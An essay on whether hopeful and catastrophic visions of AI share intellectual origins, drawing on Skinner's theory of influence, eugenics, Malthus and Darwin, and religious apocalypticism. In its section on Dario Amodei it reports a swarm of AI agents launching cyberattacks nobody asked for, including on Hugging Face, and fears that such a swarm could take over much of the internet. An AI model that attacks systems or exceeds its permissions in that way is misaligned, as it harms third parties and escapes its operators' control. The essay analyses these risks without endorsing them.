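# Whether Techno-Utopian and Techno-Apocalyptic Visions Share Intellectual Origins

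## The two visions and the claim that they are related

People who write about the long-term future of technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), often disagree over two predictions. One is that machines will help to end poverty, disease and perhaps death. The other is that machines will kill everyone or permanently take control of the world from humans. The people who make these predictions usually treat one another as opponents, but several historians and critics think both predictions come from the same older body of ideas. Testing that historical claim requires first being clear about who predicts what.

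### What the two visions predict

Techno-utopians expect technology to remove basic human limits such as scarcity, disease and death. They value growth of nearly every kind, including more wealth, more intelligence, longer lives and, in many versions, a civilisation spread among the stars. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is a present-day example. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the philosopher Émile Torres quotes Andreessen's view that AI will help with challenges "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" and that developing it is a moral obligation.

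The techno-apocalyptic vision is the expectation that technology will destroy humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its future. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, is probably its best-known proponent. He expects that if anyone builds an AI with general human abilities under conditions like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth. People who share his fear consider survival more important than speed and accept that the benefits of AI may have to come later.

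Both visions go well beyond ordinary attitudes toward technology. Many people believe in progress and expect the next decade's medicines to be better than this decade's. The average cancer drug today adds a few months of life, and they hope for a few more. A techno-utopian expects people to stop dying of cancer and, eventually, of old age.

Ordinary worry about AI is related to the techno-apocalyptic vision in much the same way. Someone may fear that software will reject job applicants because of their sex, that the police will track everyone in a crowd, or that office jobs will disappear. Researchers in AI ethics study such harms. They can be severe, and some have already happened, but a society that suffers them survives and can still change its laws. Some cases fall in between and are hard to classify. If a dictator used AI surveillance to make his rule permanent, most people would have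 lost control of the future, but to another person rather than to a machine.

A columnist in Prospect magazine complains that the argument between the two visions distracts from more immediate harms, and would rather see attention go to whom AI systems include and exclude. This criticism concerns the priorities of both camps and does not bear on whether either prediction is true.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

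Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) describes a stricter definition, which requires the machine to manage all human intellectual tasks, and notes that researchers dispute both the concept and its feasibility. A superintelligence is a machine or other mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk that humanity will go extinct or that its potential will be permanently and drastically curtailed.

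Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives the examples of indefinitely long lives, new senses such as echolocation, and the mathematical skill of a genius. Torres, whom Brennan criticises, gives a very similar list, so the two at least agree about what the word means. Writers apply it both to the mid-twentieth-century outlook of the biologist Julian Huxley and to the organised movement that began in the late 1980s, but they disagree about whether these are one tradition. A posthuman is the being that transhumanists hope for, descended from or made by humans and with capacities far beyond those of any person now alive.

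Eugenics is the programme of improving the inherited qualities of a population by influencing who has children or which genes are passed on.

### Accelerationists and doomers

An accelerationist wants advanced AI built as fast as possible and expects its benefits to outweigh its dangers. The most visible group calls itself effective accelerationism, or e/acc. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, its founders believe that an industry paralysed by fear of the future will never produce meaningful benefits. Torres explains the reasoning in a second article, Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Guillaume Verdon, who started the movement, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or near zero. If he is right, regulation delays the benefits without making anyone safer. Andreessen goes further and calls deaths that AI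 would have prevented, had it not been delayed, a form of murder. Most accelerationists also distrust government. They argue that the best defence against a dangerous AGI would be a thousand good ones in other hands, so they want developers to release advanced systems openly.

"AI doomer" is an often hostile label for someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction. Doomers expect that, at the present rate, research on making AI more capable will outpace research on alignment, which means giving an AI goals that humans can live with. They expect a very capable AI with the wrong goals to kill everyone, so they want governments to ban or slow capability research until alignment research catches up.

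The fear has spread well beyond the people who first developed it. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that in November 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of a superintelligence, and a member of the US Congress called for a ban on building one. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist who has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. That estimate makes survival far more likely than extinction, so "doomer" describes Hinton poorly, though a one-in-ten risk is enough to justify drastic policies. Wang also said he strongly believes a good outcome is possible.

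### Dario Amodei's hopes and fears

The same person can hold both techno-utopian and techno-apocalyptic visions. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, is one example.

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes what could happen if everything goes right with AI. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter." He argues that much of the progress in biology comes from a small number of discoveries, often new tools for measuring or intervening in living things, and that the same few researchers tend to make them. More talent should therefore speed up discovery, perhaps tenfold. He does not expect a hundredfold gain, because growing cells and running experiments take time. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Most diseases would disappear, billions of people could leave poverty, and the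 next generation might, with luck, live as long as they want.

This is a techno-utopian vision, though a restrained one. Amodei rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, and he thinks that copying human minds into software probably lies outside his ten-year window. In the same essay, he denies being a doomer and explains that he writes about risks so often because he sees them as the only obstacle to this future.

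Less than two years later, Amodei asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, he repeated the promise that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, then gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their own more capable successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. But he did not want companies to halt training or technical progress. In November, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that a stop or a pause was both infeasible and undesirable, but that he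 still wanted the industry to slow down.

Amodei is a limited example because he does not hold the techno-apocalyptic vision in its full strength. Earlier in 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he called humanity's odds good and objected to "doomerism", by which he meant both a belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about risk. He did accept that an AI could turn on humanity, and he listed that danger separately from mass unemployment and other economic disruption. His sincerity is also open to question. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. But Amodei had already put the hope and the fear side by side in 2024. The two are compatible because each describes what the same machine might do, depending on how people build it.

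Amodei's case leaves open where he got either idea. He says the hope came from medicine, as his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But people don't always know what has influenced them, and in the 2024 essay he also uses a science fiction novel by Iain M. Banks to explain the values he has in mind.

### The claim of a common origin

Torres made the best-known version of the shared-origins claim in Truthdig in 2023, arguing that accelerationism and AI doomerism come from the same body of ideas. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call it TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism and six other overlapping movements.

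Torres's account is roughly that transhumanists wanted to re-engineer the human species and eventually fill the universe with posthumans, and saw a superintelligent machine as the most direct way to do it. As such a machine came to seem close, some of them began to worry that it would destroy humanity, and the utopia with it, and became the doomers. Others thought that danger very small and became the accelerationists. Torres calls their quarrel a family dispute because both groups kept the original goal.

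Some of the evidence that the two visions are related comes from the people who hold them. Yudkowsky's institute began with the stated mission of accelerating progress toward artificial intelligence. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, has described himself as a doomer who is "basically e/acc" about everything except human-level AI. Asked how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, Yudkowsky answered that enough must survive to rebuild the population, which would leave a chance of reaching the stars.

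Shear's remark and Yudkowsky's answer are evidence of resemblance, because they show that some doomers want much the same future as their opponents. The institute's history is evidence of descent, because it shows one man moving from the hope to the fear. Neither is much evidence about Hinton or Sanders. A person can fear extinction simply because it would kill everyone now alive, with no interest in posthumans or settling space. Extending Torres's account to all of today's alarm would require showing how the ideas spread from a few small circles to scientists and politicians outside them.

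Critics and historians have proposed four older sources for the two visions. One is religious apocalypse, the belief that the present world will end in catastrophe and a perfected one will replace it, with technology now in the place of God. Another is eugenics, whose supporters promised a better human stock and warned that the existing one was decaying. Torres, interviewed in Tribune's *the curious sci fi beliefs of the ai tech elite* (2025), calls the step from perfecting the species to transcending it "eugenics on steroids". A third is the work of British scientists and novelists between the two world wars, who imagined humans redesigning themselves and also imagined their extinction. The most recent is the transhumanist circles of the 1990s, where Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the same early discussions. Torres combines several of these sources into a single line from eugenics through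 transhumanism to AI.

### The rival explanation

A simpler possibility is that people reach both visions by reasoning from the same premises. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out three beliefs that many people in AI now share: that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, that this process will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will then change the world within years, whereas electricity took decades. Someone who accepts all three needs no religious upbringing or transhumanist friends to see that such a machine could do enormous good if its goals were good and enormous harm if they were not. Which outcome looks likelier will depend on further questions about how such machines behave.

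In the autumn 2026 debate *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira argued the doomer side against Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist. They agreed about how fast AI was advancing, and Narayanan even expected recursive self-improvement within a year. But he put the chance of doom by 2050 at zero, because he thought that competition among many AIs, and a market in which somebody has to pay for every data centre, would keep any one system from taking over. Shapira thought that certainty unreasonable. They disagreed about competition and power, and tracing either man's intellectual ancestry would not settle that disagreement.

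Amodei makes a similar point about the hopeful vision. His picture of a good future seemed to him overdetermined, as if many separate attempts to imagine a good world would produce roughly the same picture. If so, any resemblance to an older vision is weak evidence that he inherited it.

The rival explanation is also incomplete, because it does not account for where the premises came from. Williams finds them among people who work on AI and in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, two of the movements in Torres's acronym, though he adds that AI pioneers and people with strong forecasting records take them seriously too. In *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, objects that both effective altruists and effective accelerationists take the imminent arrival of a super-powerful AGI for granted. If people learned that assumption from one another,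 the two visions still share an origin, but an earlier one. Outsiders may instead have reached it separately, from the behaviour of the machines or the logic of the argument, in which case much of the resemblance can be explained without a shared origin.

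## What would show a shared origin, and what it would prove

Ideas can resemble each other for the same reasons that words do. The French *chien* and the Italian *cane*, which mean dog, both descend from the Latin *canis*. But the word for dog in Mbabaram, an Australian Aboriginal language, was *dog*, and linguists consider its resemblance to the English word a coincidence.

People arguing about the two visions of AI often confuse three relations between them. If an older belief such as eugenics gave rise to both visions, they have a common ancestor. If people began with the utopian vision and came to the apocalyptic one by thinking about what could go wrong, the second descends from the first. And if people arrived at each vision independently, by reasoning about what a very capable machine could do, the visions merely resemble each other.

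More than one of these can be true at once. In Torres's account, the hope and the fear share an ancestor in eugenics, and the fear also grew out of the hope. Each claim needs its own evidence. Yudkowsky's change of mind would be evidence that the fear grew out of the hope even if eugenics had never existed.

### Skinner's conditions for influence

Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought at Cambridge, complained in the 1960s that his colleagues claimed influence far too easily, and he set out conditions for a sound claim in *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969). *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa* (Hyrkkänen, 1983), a Finnish article on tracing influences, lists three of them. To claim that a writer, B, took a doctrine from an earlier writer, A, a historian must show that the two doctrines are really similar, that B did not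 get the doctrine from anyone else, and that B did not reach it independently.

These conditions are very hard to meet. Skinner (1966), in *The Limits of Historical Explanations*, examined the common claim that Thomas Hobbes influenced John Locke. Even if a historian showed that Locke owned Hobbes's books, read them and wrote about them, a sceptic could still answer that Locke's ideas resembled Hobbes's by chance. Nobody can test whether Locke would have had the same ideas without Hobbes.

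Historians sometimes make a weaker claim instead, for example that Locke shared Hobbes's general outlook. Skinner thought this was worse, because it shows only that reading Locke reminds the historian of Hobbes. The vaguer the outlook, the more writers shared it, and the less reason there is to single out Hobbes.

Hyrkkänen's example is Eduard Bernstein, a German Marxist who moved to London in 1888, after Switzerland expelled the editors of his newspaper. He began attending lectures at the Fabian Society, a group of English socialists who wanted gradual reform instead of revolution, and by the late 1890s he held much the same view. His friends Friedrich Engels and Karl Kautsky had anticipated the change. Engels worried about the lectures, and Kautsky tried to persuade him to move back to Switzerland and then to the United States. Later historians agreed that the Fabians had converted him.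 The doctrines were similar, the Fabians had held theirs first, and Bernstein had certainly heard them.

Hyrkkänen thinks even this is not enough. Reformist socialists were common across the capitalist world by then, so Bernstein had other possible sources, and he may not have needed one. He and the Fabians faced similar problems, which could have led them to similar answers. Herbert Frei, one of the historians who argued that the Fabians influenced Bernstein, conceded that Bernstein might have become a reformist without them. Bernstein denied that the Fabians were his model, so the historians who argued for their influence had to explain why he would lie.

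Hyrkkänen's alternative resembles the rival explanation of the two AI visions. It also shows that evidence of contact can leave much unresolved, though critics of the AI industry often treat such evidence as decisive.

Skinner concluded that a claim of influence can never be more than a bet or a guess, though some guesses are much better than others. People usually meet an important idea in more than one place, so treating his conditions as pass-or-fail tests would rule out many influences that hardly anyone doubts. They work better as a scale, on which a claim is safer when the similarity is more specific and there are fewer alternative explanations for it. Scholars still argue over his 1969 essay. Blau's *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas and Beyond* collects thirteen chapters on it and a rejoinder by Skinner.

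Knight (2012) defends the method of the American historian Arthur Lovejoy, which Skinner had attacked. Lovejoy broke doctrines into small parts, which he called unit-ideas, and traced each one from doctrine to doctrine. This method suits the two AI visions because they reach opposite conclusions, so any common inheritance must lie in their parts. One such part is the belief that minds far greater than human ones are possible. A historian who traces this belief still has to show who learned it from whom.

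A belief can also come from both inheritance and independent reasoning. *The Role of Contexts in Understanding and Explanation* proposes explaining beliefs by traditions and dilemmas, roughly what people inherited and the new problems that made them revise it. Someone might inherit the hope for superintelligence from friends and then notice on their own that it would be hard to control.

### Reading later ideas into earlier authors

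Skinner also warned historians against finding modern doctrines in old books. One of his examples is Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century Italian political writer who compared a ruler's executive role with the people's role in making laws. Modern scholars have debated whether Marsilius founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, which holds that political freedom depends on keeping those roles apart. Skinner called the debate meaningless. The doctrine grew out of an argument about how the Roman Republic became an empire, which writers first made about two centuries after Marsilius died. Marsilius drew his remarks from Aristotle and was not discussing political freedom.

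According to the abstract of *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas*, the rule behind this example is that historians cannot say a person was doing something if he could not have recognised that as a description of what he was doing. Saying that a Victorian novelist "anticipated" AGI breaks the rule if it means that he was contributing to a debate that had not yet started. Historians can still say that he imagined intelligent machines, as long as they find out what he was arguing about at the time.

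The rule limits what historians can say an early author meant, but not what they can say later readers took from him. Skinner himself noted in 1966 that a writer's influence may come from a chance remark, or even from someone's misunderstanding of it. A transhumanist in the 1990s could therefore have badly misread an old book and still been strongly influenced by it.

Dunn (1968), in *The Identity of the History of Ideas*, reports a related complaint that histories of ideas read like sagas in which Science wrestles with Theology and no human being does anything. The claim that eugenics became transhumanism has the same flaw unless a historian names the people who read, met or taught one another. Those links are disputed in Julian Huxley's case, and Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, calls the history of transhumanism contested.

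### Darwin, Wallace and Malthus

The evidence for influence is unusually good in the case of the theory of natural selection. The case starts with Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist who published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. According to Memorial University's *Malthus On Population*, he argued that populations tend to grow exponentially while resources grow only linearly. If a population doubles every 25 years and the food supply grows by its original amount in the same time, then after a century there are sixteen times as many people and only five times as much food. Hunger or something else must hold the numbers down long before then.

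Charles Darwin already knew that breeders improve animals and plants by choosing which to breed from, but he could not see how selection would work in nature, where nobody chooses. In *Charles Darwin from his Autobiography*, he recalled that in October 1838 he happened to read Malthus "for amusement" and at once saw the answer. Animals produce more young than can survive, so they compete for food and room. The American Museum of Natural History's *A Theory by Which to Work* gives a thicker coat and drought tolerance as examples of traits that might help. An individual with such a trait tends to live longer and leave more offspring, so the trait spreads over many generations.

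Alfred Russel Wallace reached the same theory twenty years later, in 1858, while ill with fever in the Malay Archipelago. He wrote in his autobiography, *My Life* (1905), that something had reminded him of Malthus's book, which he had read about twelve years before. Darwin had not yet published his theory, so Wallace did not take it from him. If both men remembered correctly, their theories have a common ancestor in Malthus.

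Darwin and Wallace both took a specific argument from Malthus, that the arithmetic of population growth leads to a struggle most individuals must lose. In *On the Origin of Species*, Darwin described the struggle for existence as the doctrine of Malthus applied to all animals and plants. Wallace's 1858 paper does not name Malthus, but it makes the same kind of calculation for birds.

Skinner would not have accepted the two autobiographies as sufficient evidence, because a person might name a source to borrow its prestige or to hide a less respectable one. Darwin's manuscript, *Recollections of the Development of my mind & character*, is dated 1876, thirty-eight years after he read Malthus, and he seems to have got the month slightly wrong. But he wrote about Malthus in a notebook on 28 September 1838, comparing the pressure of numbers to a hundred thousand wedges. He also said that he wrote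 the recollections to amuse himself and perhaps to interest his children, so he had little reason to show off. The evidence for Wallace is weaker because it rests mainly on what he wrote decades later, long after Darwin had credited Malthus in print, and Darwin's account may have influenced his memory.

Malthus was one possible source for Darwin and Wallace. Another was the geologist Charles Lyell, whom both men had read and who had written about the struggle for existence between species. Independent discovery was also possible. Patrick Matthew, a Scottish fruit grower, published a version of natural selection in 1831 in a book about timber for ships, and Darwin said he had not known of it.

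So the case fails Skinner's condition that the later writer had no other source, at least for the idea of struggle, and it doesn't quite rule out coincidence. Darwin's notebook still makes it unreasonable to doubt that Malthus influenced him, and Malthus very probably influenced Wallace too. He gave them one step in the argument. Thousands of educated people had read Malthus without thinking of natural selection, and Darwin thought he saw the importance of struggle because he had already spent years observing animals and plants.

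### Four questions for any proposed source

Skinner's conditions and the Malthus case suggest four questions to ask about religious apocalypse, eugenics or any other proposed source of the two visions.

1. Is the resemblance specific? An unusual argument, phrase or calculation that appears in both places is good evidence. A general hope for a better world is very poor evidence, because so many people have had one.
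2. Do documents show contact? Letters, notebooks, citations and membership lists from the time are better than memoirs. An acknowledgement in a memoir is better than nothing.
3. Was another source available? The alternatives include other books, other friends and the person's own reasoning.
4. Is the inherited element still at work? One way to find out is to remove it from the present-day argument and see whether the conclusion still follows.

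Natural selection illustrates the last question. Biologists still rely on Malthus's point that living things can produce more young than their surroundings can support. Malthus also opposed public relief for the poor, but a biologist can reject that opinion without changing evolutionary theory.

Someone who claims a common ancestor has to answer these questions separately for the techno-utopian and techno-apocalyptic visions. Evidence that hopeful transhumanists drew on eugenics would not show that people who fear AI did too.

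Even if every link in a long line of descent is plausible, a historian may be wrong to be confident in the whole line. A line from Victorian eugenics to a present-day AI company, for example, might have four links, each from one group of people to the next. If each link were 80 per cent likely and independent of the others, the whole line would be only about 41 per cent likely.

### The genetic fallacy and the proper uses of origins

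Even good evidence that the two visions share an origin would not show that either is false. Judging a belief true or false only by where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Darwin drew on Malthus in developing his theory of natural selection, and the theory is true even though Malthus badly underestimated how fast food supplies could grow. *Against TESCREALISM* accuses Torres and Gebru of this fallacy and asks whether readers should discount all of the philosopher John Rawls's ideas because he, according to the essay, supported eugenics.

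Origins can still be worth knowing because they sometimes expose an unexamined assumption. Many people think that a healthy human body has a temperature of exactly 37°C, a figure that the German physician Carl Wunderlich made standard in 1868. Someone who learns this may wonder how good his thermometers were and look for newer measurements, which tend to give a slightly lower average. The history gives a reason to check the figure, though it does not show that the figure is wrong.

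An unreliable origin can also undermine a belief. Suppose a woman looks at a clock, decides that it is ten past four, and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. It may still be ten past four, but she no longer has any reason to think so. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. It needs two premises: that a certain process produced the belief, and that the process would have produced it whether or not the belief was true. The argument fails if the believer has other evidence, such as a phone that also shows ten past four.

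A debunking argument against AI doomers would have to show that they would expect catastrophe however machines behaved, perhaps because their upbringing or friends had taught them to expect the end of the world. That may be true of some, but it doesn't answer a doomer whose evidence is how AI systems behave in tests. A successful argument would remove one person's reason for expecting disaster, but it wouldn't show that AI is safe. If both visions came from a shared unreliable source, the same objection would apply to utopian hopes.

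Knowing where a belief came from also helps in judging how much weight to give to agreement. If a hundred engineers agree that superintelligence is near, their agreement is impressive if each reached that conclusion from their own work, but it adds little to the book's own case if they all got the idea from one book. White's complaint that both effective altruists and accelerationists take AGI for granted is strongest when read this way. The assumption can look safer than it is because even opponents accept it, but their agreement is not independent evidence if they learned it from the same source.

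### Statistics and birth control

Modern statistics is a hard case for the view that a eugenic origin discredits an idea. Three of the people who developed it wanted to change who had children and how many. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, developed the idea of correlation while studying human measurements and the inheritance of traits such as height. Karl Pearson, who worked out much of the mathematics, became the first Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London. Ronald Fisher, who later held the same chair, invented the analysis of variance and much of the modern theory of experiments.

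The statisticians and the eugenicists were the same people, so contact between the two groups needs no further evidence. But a correlation coefficient is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and its formula contains no premise about who should have children. An agronomist who uses it to compare rainfall with wheat yields is using the eugenicists' tool without relying on their beliefs about eugenics.

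In 1925 Pearson and Margaret Moul published a study of Jewish immigrant children in London and used it to argue against unrestricted immigration. Their eugenics shaped both the questions they asked and the policy they drew from the answers. A reader can object to both and still use Pearson's correlation coefficient.

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a subtler case in *Statistics in Britain, 1865–1930* (1981). Pearson and his former assistant Udny Yule disagreed about how to measure association when data come in categories, such as vaccinated or unvaccinated, and survived or died. Yule used only the counts. Pearson assumed that a continuous, bell-shaped quantity lay behind each category, which let him compare the inheritance of eye colour with that of height. MacKenzie argued that Pearson's interest in eugenics helps to explain this preference. Yule objected that people who have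 died of smallpox are all equally dead. His objection concerns the data, and it would be just as strong if Pearson had had no interest in eugenics. MacKenzie's history helps show why a doubtful assumption seemed natural to Pearson.

The birth-control movement has eugenic roots too. Margaret Sanger opened the first birth-control clinic in the United States in 1916, and Marie Stopes opened the first in Britain five years later. Both wanted to free women from unwanted pregnancies and to stop people they considered unfit from having children, by sterilisation if necessary. But the movement also had other roots. British campaigners were already promoting contraception as a remedy for poverty in the 1870s, and they called themselves Malthusians, although Malthus had thought contraception immoral.

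People who defend contraception today usually say that a woman should decide for herself whether to have children. That argument does not depend on the eugenic premise, and it conflicts with forced sterilisation. In 2020 Planned Parenthood of Greater New York announced that it would take Sanger's name off its Manhattan clinic, and it did not have to give up contraception to do this. But the older attitude survived in some places. In 1973 a federally funded clinic in Alabama sterilised two Black sisters, aged 12 and 14, after their mother had put her mark on a consent form she could not read.

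A critic of transhumanism can accept all of this and reply that correlation and contraception are acceptable because people can now use them without the eugenic element. Transhumanism, the critic would say, should face the same test. If a present-day vision of the future still ranks people's worth by intelligence, for example, it has kept the objectionable part, and it can't be defended by pointing out that statistics has not.

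The reply is sound, but it requires the critic to find the ranking in what transhumanists or AI researchers now write and do. A reader who found it there could object to it without having heard of Galton. The history would still suggest where to look, and it can help with an ambiguous phrase such as "improving humanity", which eugenicists used for choosing who should have children and a doctor might use for curing malaria.

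## Religious apocalypse and the secular idea of extinction

Religion is the oldest source that anyone has proposed for the two visions. The argument for it has three premises, and a reader can accept any of them and still reject the next. The first is that Jewish and Christian writers expected a catastrophe to end the present world and a perfect world to follow it. The second is that modern believers in progress kept this pattern but replaced God with human effort. The third is that writers on the future of AI took the pattern from these believers in progress.

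Many critics use the comparison with religion as an insult. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026), for example, describes the technology industry as in thrall to an "AI cult". Such insults don't show that ideas about technology descend from religious ones, but several historians and philosophers have tried to provide evidence that they do.

### Destruction followed by a perfect world

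In the Book of Revelation, wars and plagues devastate the Earth, Christ defeats the forces of evil, and the dead rise for judgement. A new heaven and a new earth then replace the old ones, and nobody suffers or dies there. Two Jewish works from about the same time, *4 Ezra* and *2 Baruch*, follow a similar pattern. The pattern may be older, as *The Clash of Eschatologies* traces beliefs about the end of time back at least to Zoroaster, an ancient Persian prophet. The belief that the world will be totally transformed into a perfected state is called millenarianism, after the thousand years for which Christ reigns in Revelation.

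The perfected world is essential to the pattern. In a book excerpt in ThePrint, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci points out that most films called "apocalyptic" show only the end of the world, whereas Jewish and Christian believers expected something better to come of it. By that standard, a machine that kills everyone does not bring about an apocalypse.

Few scholars doubt that these religious writers linked destruction with perfection, but it is harder to show that secular people inherited the combination. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), the British historian Norman Cohn studied millenarian movements among the poor and uprooted of medieval Europe. In 1534, for example, a group of Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster, drove out people who refused a second baptism, abolished private property and waited for Christ's return while a bishop's army besieged them. Cohn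 thought that the Nazis and the communists had revived the same fantasy, in which a chosen group destroys a corrupt world and inherits a perfect one. His medieval evidence is detailed, but he supports the modern part of his case mostly by analogy. Friedrich Engels wrote admiringly about Thomas Müntzer, a millenarian preacher of the 1520s, but he was already a communist by then.

In *Meaning in History* (1949), the German philosopher Karl Löwith made the broader claim that only people brought up to expect history to reach a goal would look for a direction in history as a whole. Jews and Christians had this expectation, he argued, while Greek historians generally thought that events moved in cycles, like the seasons. In his view, Condorcet, Hegel and Marx kept looking for a direction after they had stopped relying on God to provide it. Löwith connects the religious and secular views partly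 through Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian abbot who divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Joachim expected the last and best age to come on Earth, within history, which made it easier for later thinkers to imagine reaching it by their own efforts.

The historian David Noble applied the argument to machines in *The Religion of Technology* (1997). He claimed that some medieval monks came to see the practical crafts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, and that the same hope later inspired space engineers, geneticists and AI researchers. One of his best cases is Francis Bacon, who wrote at the end of *Novum Organum* (1620) that humans lost their innocence and their power over nature in the Fall, and that they could partly recover their innocence through religion and their power through the arts and sciences. But for centuries nearly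 every European engineer was a Christian, so finding piety among them does not show that it shaped what they built. The sociologist James Hughes accepts much of the comparison with religion, but he calls Noble's book "somewhat overwrought" in his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

### Geraci on Moravec and Kurzweil

Geraci has made the most detailed case about AI. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans to live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular books about AI. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) lists the main ones as *Mind Children* and *Robot*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and *The Singularity Is Near*, by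 the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Geraci's religious sources are Revelation, the letters of Paul, *4 Ezra*, *2 Baruch* and *1 Enoch*.

| | Ancient apocalyptic writers | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies make people learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will change it | God's plan | The evolution of technology |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and later a universe that thinks |
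| The new body | A glorified, angelic one | A robot, then only software |
| The dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them so well that they live again |

In both columns, the change is near and nobody can prevent it. This resemblance is much more specific than a general hope for a better world, and Kurzweil has noticed it himself. He calls his work a "spiritual quest", and *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke photograph of him holding a sign with the book's title, like a street preacher.

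Geraci goes further and says that the Western belief in mind uploading results from Jewish and Christian apocalyptic beliefs. He supports this by comparing the West with Japan. In Japan's Shinto tradition, sacred power can reside in manufactured objects as well as in rocks and trees. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for the robots. Geraci thinks such beliefs help explain why the Japanese welcome robots into public life, and he treats Japan as evidence that people can combine religion and robotics without expecting an apocalypse.

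The comparison is suggestive, but Japan and the United States differ in much besides religion. Moravec and Kurzweil also had other possible sources. Someone who dislikes the thought of dying and thinks that a mind is a pattern of information could come up with uploading without drawing on Paul. Kurzweil has often said that he wants to bring back his father, who died in 1970, and that wish doesn't require a religious source. Geraci concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds by studying ancient Christianity. The resemblance therefore fits the first of Skinner's conditions for influence well and the other two poorly.

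### Why one tradition can produce both moods

The books Geraci studied are mostly hopeful, so they reveal little about where the fear of AI comes from. Hughes tries to explain both the hope and the fear. He sorts Christian millenarians by what they think people can do about the end. Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until Christ returns and don't think humans can change the timing, so the best a believer can do is save souls before then. Postmillennialists think people have to build a righteous society before Christ returns, and this belief inspired some campaigners against slavery. Amillennialists think the kingdom has already begun, for example through the work of the Church.

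Believers who share a scripture can therefore differ greatly in mood, and one believer can dread the coming disasters while longing for what follows them. Hughes finds four typical errors among them. Two are too much optimism and too much pessimism about the outcome. The other two are fatalism, the belief that nothing anyone does will matter, and messianism, the belief that one person, group or project has a unique part to play in saving the world. Kurzweil, who says that technology advanced steadily through wars, plagues and depressions, would be both an optimist and a fatalist. Someone who expected machines to kill everyone unless his own institute found a way to prevent it would be a pessimist and a messianist.

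Hughes's main example of the two moods in AI is Kurzweil and Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy called on scientists to voluntarily give up research on genetics, robotics and nanotechnology because the products might copy themselves and escape control. He and Kurzweil agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when, but disagreed mainly about how things would turn out. In 2005 they jointly condemned publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. The views they visibly shared were technical forecasts, so their case supports a religious explanation no better than it supports the rival one, that people reason to both visions from the same premises.

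Hughes doesn't think that someone is wrong just for having a millenarian attitude. People were right to be terrified during the Cuban missile crisis, for example. He also says that apocalyptic fears helped motivate the work done before 2000 to repair software that stored years as two digits. Many analysts think this work prevented serious failures.

Hughes's account also challenges Geraci's. Hughes thinks that millenarian hopes occur in nearly every culture, citing a Buddhist prophecy about Maitreya, the future Buddha. In the prophecy, people build a civilisation after a terrible war, where they live for thousands of years and marry at an average age of 500. Trees in the public squares provide whatever anyone wishes for. This is closer to a techno-utopian vision than much of Revelation is, yet it arose without Christian influence. If people in very different societies invent such futures,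 the likeness between Kurzweil's vision and Revelation is weaker evidence that his came from Christianity, though Christianity could still have supplied some of the details.

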